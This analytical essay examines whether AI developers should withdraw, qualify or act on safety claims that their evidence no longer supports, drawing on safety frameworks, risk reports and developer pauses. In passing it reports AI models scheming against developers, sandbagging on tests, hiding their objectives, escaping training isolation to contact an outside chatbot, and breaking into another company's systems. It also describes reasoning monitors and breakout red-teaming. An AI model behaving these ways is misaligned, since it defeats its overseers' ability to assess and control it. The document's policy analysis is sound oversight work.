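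People may have a duty to speak up about claims they didn't make. Lackey (2018) argues in *The Duty to Object* that someone who hears a colleague present a rumour of plagiarism as fact seems obliged to say it is only a rumour. If a bystander can have that duty, the person who made the claim should have one at least as strong, because they are responsible for the claim and usually best placed to correct it.

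However, Kukla points out in *The Ethics of Retraction* (2023) that people often change their commitments as they learn more without retracting anything. A developer that publishes a new assessment of a new model is usually just updating its view, but it needs to withdraw the old claim when people are still acting on it.

### Who would decide differently

Matthew Vermaire's *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* (2020) gives an example of such reliance. You tell a friend that the local hat store will give free hats to its first ten customers tomorrow, and the friend camps outside. Late that night you realise you may have the wrong date. You should obviously phone your friend, even though the promotion may well be tomorrow. If your friend had shown no interest in hats and gone to bed, the call could wait.

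In the earlier example, readers who trust the claim put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1.4%, while the developer puts it at 20%. Suppose a user gains 1 from deploying the model and loses 20 if it is dangerous. A user who trusts the claim expects a loss of 0.28, which is less than the gain, and so deploys the model. With the developer's estimate, the same user would expect a loss of 4 and would not deploy it.

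In four cases out of five, the model is harmless and the user gives up a gain of 1 by stopping. In the fifth, the user avoids a net loss of 19. On average, stopping avoids a net loss of 3, so withdrawing the claim that the model is not dangerous would be worthwhile here even though the claim is probably true.

Other users would do the same thing with or without the notice:

| Loss if the model is dangerous | Expected loss at 1.4% | Expected loss at 20% | Effect of the withdrawal |
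|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.8 | None, since the user deploys either way |
| 20 | 0.28 | 4 | The user stops |
| 100 | 1.4 | 20 | None, since the user never deploys |

When the gain is 1, a withdrawal changes the decision only for users who could lose between 5 and about 71, and it changes nothing for readers who never believed the claim. If the test has lost only part of its value and the chance of danger is 12%, the user with 20 to lose should still stop, because the expected loss of 2.4 exceeds the gain.

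Delay makes a withdrawal less useful. Suppose this user has already built the model into a product and would have to pay 2 to remove it. Stopping is now worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 15%, up from 5%. At 20% the user should still stop, but at 12% the notice comes too late to help.

The calculation also assumes that the user bears the loss. In a catastrophe most of the loss would fall on other people, so a company deciding whether to buy a model might rationally ignore the notice. Governments, insurers and others who have to consider harm to the public would then be the readers most likely to act on it. The argument from reliance is strong for claims that such readers use to make decisions, and weak for claims about a model that nobody uses any more.

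### What outsiders can do with an admitted gap

Once a developer says that it can't support a claim, other people can try to supply the missing evidence or show that the claim is wrong. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) describes a routine that oil companies have for this. They distinguish "unknown" risks, which the company did not expect even if someone in it knew of them, from "known" risks, which it has documented and which management has either accepted or made a plan to reduce. Investigators of accidents and near misses deliberately try to turn unknown risks into known ones.

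Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their paper for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. They examined the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and accused the companies of implying knowledge they don't have. In several passages, they added words they thought the companies should have used. For example, where Anthropic described its existing safeguards as appropriate for its current models, they inserted "we believe".

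Collman and colleagues also object that several companies treat a model's test score as the limit of its ability. They want developers to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, as they say NASA does for catastrophic failures. They want these estimates made public largely so that outsiders can challenge and correct them, though companies might object that critics would attack the numbers.

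In 2025, another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, compared companies' test results with their safety claims and concluded that the results mostly didn't support the claims. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four main biology tests and came close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain why, given these results, it judged that o3 could not yet do so.

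Meta's claim that its model lacked dangerous cybersecurity abilities is an especially clear case of a claim that was true but unsupported. Meta based it on low test scores. When other researchers repeated the tests and took more care to bring out what the model could do, its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, though the model still wasn't dangerous.

The biology claims soon changed. About three months after the comparison, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies relied instead on safeguards against misuse and on security to stop criminals from stealing the models.

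Outside reviewers could now examine those safeguards, which was more useful than asking whether a model could pass another biology test. Stein-Perlman found decent evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections against misuse, but almost no information about Google DeepMind's. He found reason to doubt xAI's, because its model still answered direct questions about making sarin gas. He also noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard to exclude many insiders just before the company had to meet it.

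However, the companies were mostly describing new models and were not openly withdrawing what they had said about older ones. Stein-Perlman and the researchers who repeated Meta's tests found problems without any admission from the companies, because enough of the evidence was public. An admission is most useful when the evidence is private, as when Anthropic said only in its unpublished report that it might already have passed its threshold.

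Collman and colleagues' criticism still applied to most of the industry at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without recording or explaining the change, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the change was sensible. The scores measure written policies, so actual practice may have been better or worse.

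Anthropic's 2026 risk reports gave the critics some of what they wanted, but the ratings were still in words, so readers had to decide for themselves what probability "very low" meant.

### If nobody can make the full case

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers probably won't produce better evidence in time to avoid this problem. He considered "high-assurance" safety cases, which might have to show that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. He thought companies would have less than a 20% chance of being able to make such a case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts.

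One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect its models from the most capable governments. Another is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Greenblatt thought he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3% even if all the available evidence turned out well, which he considered unlikely. The company would then need another argument strong enough to justify cutting the risk estimate twelvefold.

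He also distinguished an 80% chance that a model is safe from an 80% chance of being able to show that it is safe. The first may be much easier to reach. A developer could therefore spend years believing that its model is probably safe without being able to show it, as in the worked example.

Greenblatt thought that a company that paused alone would lose its influence over more reckless competitors, so he did not conclude that the more responsible companies should stop. He preferred ordinary risk analysis to safety cases that companies were unlikely to complete, and wanted researchers to focus on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety methods work best.

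By late 2026, little had happened to prove Greenblatt wrong, and OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration. If developers are going to release models based on their best guesses, they have good reason to label them as guesses. But Greenblatt also doubted that companies would change course because they could not make a safety case, and there is the same reason to doubt that they would change course after withdrawing a claim if the withdrawal committed them to nothing.

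### What a withdrawal notice should contain

A good notice has five parts. For the worked example, it might read as follows, with invented names and dates.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | "We said that the catastrophic risk from Model B was very low." |
| The date | "We published this on 10 June and withdraw it as of 2 September." |
| The reason | "Model B passes every task in our main test, so the test can't tell us whether it is dangerous. We did not know this in June." |
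| The replacement belief | "We think Model B is probably not dangerous, but we put the chance that it is at about 20%." |
| Who should act | "Customers who could lose more than five times what they gain should stop using Model B until we publish new evidence." |

The developer should quote the original claim exactly in the withdrawal notice and link to the notice from every page where the claim appears. Kukla observes that researchers often keep citing scientific papers after journals have retracted them. A reader who finds only the old safety report has no reason to look for a correction.

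A developer should give its reason for withdrawing a safety claim, because readers may otherwise ignore the notice. Vermaire imagines a scientist, Zane, who blames a paint factory for killing the trout in a lake. Years later he applies for a well-paid job at the factory's parent company and retracts the statement without explanation. A former colleague who knows about the application has no reason to change her mind about what killed the trout. Readers of an unexplained safety notice could likewise suspect that the developer's lawyers wanted it. The developer should also state whether its evidence was good when it made the claim, so that readers can tell new information from an old mistake.

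Stating the replacement belief keeps some readers from concluding that the model is dangerous, which the developer doesn't believe either. A speaker can retract a statement without saying that it is false, as Vermaire notes, but a worried customer who hears only the bad news about the test may not see the difference.

The notice also has to reach the people who relied on the claim. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues describe Heather, who promises to repair Jack's car and later takes back the promise while talking to Jonah. Jack still expects her to fix the car, and is entitled to. A developer that made its claim to customers and governments should write to them directly as well as publishing the notice.

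Finally, the developer has to stop using the claim. Kukla argues that a retraction fails if the speaker doesn't. A company that announces on its website that it is withdrawing the claim "very low risk" has not withdrawn it if its sales staff still quote the phrase or the company still relies on it in its next safety report.

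## The case for keeping the claim with a caveat

A developer that withdraws a safety claim is publicly saying that it no longer has adequate grounds for the claim, and losing one test doesn't always show that this is true. People who prefer a caveat would keep the original claim, stated with less confidence, until some evidence points against it. Anthropic more or less did this in August 2026, when it kept its "low" rating for automated research but with less confidence.

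### What the remaining evidence can support

In the worked example, the developer had only one test, so losing it raised the chance of danger from 1.4% back to 20%. Suppose the developer also has an outside tester's findings, which are four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, and a record of staff use, which is four and a half times as likely. If the two are independent, together they favour safety by 18 to one, as the lost test did, so the chance of danger is again 1.4%. The developer would be wrong to announce that it could no longer support the claim, though it should say that the evidence has changed.

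Real assessments often combine evidence in this way. METR (2026) based its September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also used its knowledge of trends in earlier models and ran only a few tests of its own. In February, Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models to argue that sabotage was unlikely, and a saturated test of research ability does not undermine that argument.

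But the 212 benchmark scores are not independent evidence. If a model recognises tests and holds back, it may distort many of the scores at once. Most of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 also came from the company selling it, which could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. When two findings share a flaw, their combined weight is much less than 18 to one.

Some of the evidence for a claim may also be too sensitive to publish. The claim can still be well supported, and an outside evaluator such as METR can vouch for it.

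But private evidence can weaken a claim as well as support it. Brinsa showed that Anthropic was less sure in its private August report than in the public one. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore can't assume that the evidence a developer withholds supports its claim. They need an evaluator who is free to say when it doesn't. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although the reviewers expected different terms in future.

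### Months without an incident

Other evidence arrives only after the developer has made its claim. When METR reviewed the February claim about Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on early results from a test called MirrorCode and on general impressions from the model's public use, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

How strongly a period without visible incidents supports a safety claim depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause one in that time. The table assumes an initial 20% chance that the model is dangerous and that safe models cause no incidents.

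| Chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident by now | Chance of danger after no incidents |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

If many people would use and talk about an ability, such as automating a field of research, a period with no reports of it is good evidence that the model lacks it.

Months without an incident are weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in any month. It would take about 27 months without an incident to bring the chance of danger back down to 1.4%. If the monthly chance were 1%, it would take 24 years. Developers replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 less than four months after the month of its claim about Opus 4.6.

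Delayed harms may not show up in an early record. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon might need years to build it, and a model with dangerous goals might behave well until it has more power.

The developer also has to be watching, and Anthropic had overlooked the eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of how much use can go unfiltered. If nothing goes wrong in a large number of independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. If none of those 133 million chats had led to harm, the rate would be below about one in 44 million. But contractors are not a random sample of people who want weapons, so we could infer little from that figure about what a determined attacker could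 do.

A good safety record also applies mainly to the model that produced it. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic left out most of the evidence from public use of Claude Opus 4 because it wanted an analysis it could reuse for later models. A developer that keeps its claim because of a good record should limit the claim to that model and the ways people have used it.

### When readers hear "dangerous"

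A reader who sees "we withdraw our claim that this model is safe" may conclude that the model is dangerous, which the developer doesn't believe and has no evidence for. The withdrawal would then replace one false impression with another.

This mistake can lead users to give up a model for no good reason. In the worked example, the developer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%, but a reader who thinks the notice means the model failed a safety test might put it at 70%. A user who gains 1 from the model and would lose 4 if it is dangerous has an expected loss of 0.8 at 20%, and so should keep using it, but a user who believes the chance is 70% expects to lose 2.8 and stops.

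However, readers can also overlook a caveat, and that mistake can lead to a much larger loss. With these figures, a user who wrongly stops gives up at most about 0.7 on average. A user who misses the caveat, still believes the chance is 1.4% and wrongly continues could lose about 13 on average. This argument therefore supports the caveat only if the developer expects far more readers to panic at a withdrawal than to overlook a caveat, or expects most of its users to have little to lose.

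The reaction to Anthropic's August report suggests that a caveat doesn't prevent the first mistake either. Anthropic didn't withdraw any claims, but it raised its rating for misalignment, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and The Next Web concludes that the company was responding to uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) explains that Anthropic still considered the risks low. Its headline mentions only rising risks, which is a fair summary of a higher rating, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that the company was partly expressing doubt about its own evidence.

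The replacement belief in a withdrawal notice protects best against this misreading if it stands in the same sentence as the withdrawal.

### The cost of going first

Suppose two developers sell equally risky models and neither can still support its safety claim, but only one withdraws it. If a customer who stands to lose 20 reads the notice and switches to the other developer, the first developer has lost a customer without making anyone safer, because the customer's expected loss is still 4.

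Journalists and regulators will also look harder at a company that admits a problem, and people suing it can quote the admission. If the company withdraws the claim because its model succeeded at every test of a dangerous ability, competitors and attackers can learn from the notice what the model can do.

Anthropic described part of this fear in its October 2026 S-1, where it warned investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists the possible consequences the company saw: investigations, rules applied to it selectively, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company also feared enforcement that rivals in a similar position might escape.

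This is weak evidence about withdrawals. Anthropic was writing about its values, its political advocacy and its executives' statements, not about admitting that it could no longer support a safety claim. Companies also routinely warn investors that changes in policy could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle points out in *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). A company about to sell shares has good reason to list even the risks it thinks are small.

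The fear has some basis. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. However, the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses, and a company could admit that its evidence was weak without getting into that kind of conflict.

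Despite the fear, Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will host outside evaluators but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the whole industry does.

Candour can also improve a company's reputation. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but came away from the August one with a "moderately positive" impression despite the mistakes it disclosed. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least that bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. That favourable impression assumes, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst mistakes.

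Customers did not desert Anthropic either. Its revenue in the third quarter, when it published that report, was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered even this disappointing, but attributed it to unpopular models and strong competition. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned if it had said less, so studies of companies that admit faults in their accounts offer a better measure of the penalty.

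The problem of rivals staying silent is harder to dismiss, but it is mainly a reason for governments or large customers to ask every developer whether it can still support its safety claims. A public notice makes that easier by identifying a test that may no longer work on a rival's model either.

### Too many notices

If developers withdrew a claim every time someone raised a doubt, readers might stop paying attention. Lists of warnings can get very long. The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Few investors will read it all. Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate with some parts that matter, and withdrawal notices could become the same.

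Companies have made a related argument to regulators. In early 2025, the European Union was drafting a code of practice to help makers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. Under the second draft, developers of the riskiest models would report every six months on whether they were following their safety policies and whether those policies were adequate. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page submission, argued that this would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce "redundant documentation". It proposed that developers instead update their reports on a model when they thought "major shifts in a model's risk profile" made it necessary.

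The submission's first page names no author, but Germany's lobbying register lists it under Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026). Twelve European digital associations shared Microsoft's complaint and still found the reporting duties in the third draft too cumbersome (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*).

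Microsoft had a reasonable point about routine reports, which a company has to write even if nothing has changed. A withdrawal is different because something has to happen first. But Microsoft's preferred trigger, a change in the model's "risk profile", might miss the most important cases. When a test saturates, the model may be no more dangerous than before, but the developer's knowledge has changed. The developer could honestly conclude that the risk profile had not shifted even though its own estimate of the danger had risen from 1.4% to 20%.

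A better trigger for a notice would be a loss of support that could change what a reader does. If new doubts raise the chance of danger from 1.4% to 2%, the user with 20 to lose should carry on and a short correction is enough, but at 12% that user should stop. Developers make few headline claims (Anthropic rated four kinds of risk in February), so notices limited to changes that affect readers' decisions should be rare enough for people to read.

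### When a caveat does the same work

A caveat can replace a withdrawal if readers of only the main claim and the caveat would make the same decision as readers of a full withdrawal notice. That depends on where the caveat appears, how specific it is and whether the headline rating changes. Anthropic's documents from 2026 vary widely on all three.

| Document | Where the caveat appears | How specific it is | Change in the headline rating |
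|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Mostly in the body, with a hint in the summary table | Says that most of the tests are saturated | None |
| August report, misalignment | In the explanation of the rating | Cites incidents in cybersecurity tests | From "very low" to "low" |
| Safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 | In a list of changes on page 2 | Gives the old wording, the new wording and the section | None needed |
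| S-1 | On the cover | Says only that the information is incomplete and may change | No rating |

The caveat in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most prominent but the least useful. It covers the whole prospectus, so investors can't tell from it which statements are doubtful. A qualified rating can have the same weakness. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 gives an overall rating of "very low but not negligible", but readers can't learn from that phrase alone what might be wrong with the evidence.

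By contrast, the February caveat on automated research was specific enough for an expert to see that the tests no longer worked, but a customer who read only the summary table would have kept relying on "very low".

The caveat also has to reach the people who use the claim. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". That is an important caveat to any claim that misalignment is unlikely, but customers and governments who rely on the risk reports may never read a share prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus.

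In the worked example, "very low risk, although our main test is saturated" would not be enough, because readers could not tell that the developer's estimate is now 20%. "Probably not dangerous, but we put the chance at 20% because our main test no longer works" would be enough, but it replaces the original claim and so effectively withdraws it. Adding a caveat without changing the headline claim is adequate only when the remaining evidence still supports that claim.

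A developer can also easily add a caveat to the original document. Six days after publishing its safety document for Claude Opus 4.8, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" and recorded the correction and its date near the front. It could use the same place to note that a safety rating is no longer supported.

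## The case that a withdrawal must have consequences

A developer could publish an honest withdrawal notice and then carry on as before. Suppose it announces that Model B is probably not dangerous, puts the chance of danger at 20%, and keeps selling the model with the same safeguards. The model is as risky as it was before the notice. People who hold the third position think that a developer that loses the support for a safety claim must both tell the public and reduce the risk, by adding safeguards, limiting the model's use or stopping work on it.

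In the worked example, suppose the developer's safeguards only just kept the chance of catastrophe within a limit of 0.1% when it published the claim. If its estimate of the danger returns to 20% and it relabels the claim as a best guess but keeps the same safeguards, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.4%, or 14 times the limit.

Disclosure alone might make things worse. A company that used to release a model only when it could show that the model was safe may relabel a few claims, then release models on its best guess and be praised for honesty. Competitors can then cite the company as a precedent. A withdrawal notice also leaves customers to decide whether to use the model, though they would bear little of the loss from a catastrophe. But readers of the notice are still better informed, so disclosure does harm only if the developer would otherwise have done more to reduce the risk.

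### What followed "cannot rule out"

Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the requirement also applied if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

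Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. They included filters that checked requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out the very large file containing a trained model. Anthropic had begun preparing these measures before it needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The doubt therefore led Anthropic to spend some money and computing power, but it did not stop the release.

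Shortly before ASL-3 security took effect, Anthropic also excluded many insiders from the list of thieves it had to stop, as Stein-Perlman noticed. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the filters. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company at the time for retreating from its promises. The exclusion may have been sensible, but a required safeguard does less to reduce risk if the developer can relax it shortly before it applies.

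OpenAI used the same words in August 2026, with much greater consequences. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. A model has this ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too.

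Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would develop the model more slowly until it had the right safeguards. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring alone used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly in response to July's incident, in which other models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

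By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for this confirmation, it would have spent another 25 days developing Astra under safeguards meant for a weaker model.

Later that month OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is a less useful precedent for cases where a safety claim has lost its support, because OpenAI had a bad result from a working test. In the worked example, such a result raises the chance of danger to 70%, and few people would defend a release at that level.

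That August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its second Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

| Model | What the developer could not show | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | That it was far enough below the weapons threshold | Stronger safeguards, and the release went ahead |
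| Astra, August 2026 | That it lacked Critical hacking ability | Paused work, stricter security and a slower release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | That it behaved well enough (it fell short in tests) | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | That AI had not yet doubled the pace of research | Anthropic stated the doubt only in its private report and did not pause |

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

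After these events, OpenAI tried to turn such responses into a rule. In September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, introduced safety cases and reviews at each stage of a model's life. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release.

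The document also contains the kind of admission that supporters of the third position want. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind several barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The reviews are only as strict as their standard of evidence, which OpenAI largely sets itself. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

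A developer can also fail to follow its own rules on time. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was highest-priority, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

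The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Promises to halt were once common in developers' safety policies. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists them as a shared feature. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

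Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

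Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race against a less careful competitor, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

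Anthropic's reasoning is a much stronger argument against a long halt by one company than against safeguards that a company can add while it keeps working, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can stop part of its training while its main rival continues, but two weeks is too short to test whether a company that stops would lose its influence.

Version 3.0 resembles the relabelling that the third position criticises. Anthropic openly replaced a promise it might not keep with "public goals", and it will grade its own progress on them. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. But it can acknowledge this and still continue. If its reasons for continuing depend heavily on what other developers are doing, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit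 Trust, which helps oversee the company. This requirement is a consequence, but it changes who makes the decision and does not reduce the risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had outside reviewers grade nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" but still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. Axios notes that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, but their complaint about Anthropic's pause commitment doesn't depend on their opinions, because the company itself describes the change.

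### Who has to prove what

Version 3.0 also changed a rule that bears more directly on lost support. Under the 2025 version of that rule, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. A saturated test could therefore trigger the safeguards by itself, because it could leave Anthropic unable to determine this. The 2025 rule is close to Barrett and colleagues' strict rule for unresolved doubts.

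Under version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold for automated research when Anthropic determines that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A saturated test no longer triggers anything by itself, because Anthropic must first make that determination.

The wording in force from July partly reverses this, because Anthropic can now meet the threshold by expecting the pace of progress to double, which is easier than establishing a doubling. But the new baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which is harder to double than an average over 2018–2024, so the new wording is not clearly stricter or looser than the old.

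Under version 3.0, Anthropic's plans for this threshold are ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. When the company announced in November that it had met the threshold, those terms did not require it to stop any work unless one of the two conditions about competitors applied.

### When crossing a threshold seems not to count

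Companies sometimes reach a threshold and conclude that they drew it in the wrong place. Mowshowitz argues that they should honour it anyway, even when crossing it doesn't seem to count. A company sets a threshold in advance because it expects to be under pressure later, and it has most to gain from finding fault with the threshold just as a model is about to cross it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or is making an excuse.

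Anthropic has made such changes to its policy more than once. The first version included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described called for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It recorded both changes and gave reasons, which some companies did not do, according to Stelling and colleagues.

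Under Mowshowitz's rule, a company that honours a badly drawn threshold may spend heavily on safeguards that protect nobody. But it can limit the expense by applying the safeguards first and arguing afterwards, as Anthropic planned to do with Opus 4. It could also redraw the threshold for future models while honouring the old one for the model that crossed it. OpenAI did something similar. In August, eleven days after invoking its framework, it announced that it would revise the framework, but it still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra in September.

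### Would developers stop admitting gaps?

If every admission brings a costly halt, developers have a reason to keep quiet, and perhaps a stronger reason not to look for problems. Suppose a halt costs a developer 10, and hiding a problem costs it 30 if someone finds out. A developer that cares only about these costs will admit the problem if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If it only has to add interim safeguards that cost 2, it will admit the problem if the chance is above one in 15.

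The best rule then depends on how often outsiders discover such problems. In the table, a halt is assumed to prevent all of the expected harm from a model, and interim safeguards 60% of it. The chance of discovery is assumed to be spread evenly across developers, either from 0 to 100% or from 0 to 50%.

| What an admission brings | Harm prevented if discovery is likely (0–100%) | Harm prevented if discovery is unlikely (0–50%) |
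|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0% | 0% |
| Interim safeguards | 56% (93% of developers admit the gap) | 52% (87% admit it) |
| A halt | 67% (67% admit it) | 33% (33% admit it) |

With these invented figures, a halt prevents more harm than interim safeguards when discovery is likely, but less when it is unlikely. The first row understates the value of candour because it leaves out readers who protect themselves after an admission. Even so, the objection is a better argument for milder consequences than for no consequences.

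The evidence from real cases is mixed. OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra the day after reaching that conclusion, even though its framework attached burdensome requirements to such a finding. But the announcement came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when silence would have been unusually risky. A pause can also benefit the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

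In August, when its policy could no longer trigger an automatic halt, Anthropic was less candid about automated research in public than in private. Removing the halt was not enough to produce candour. It may have helped elsewhere, because people who write a risk report that can't block a release have less reason to play down what they find.

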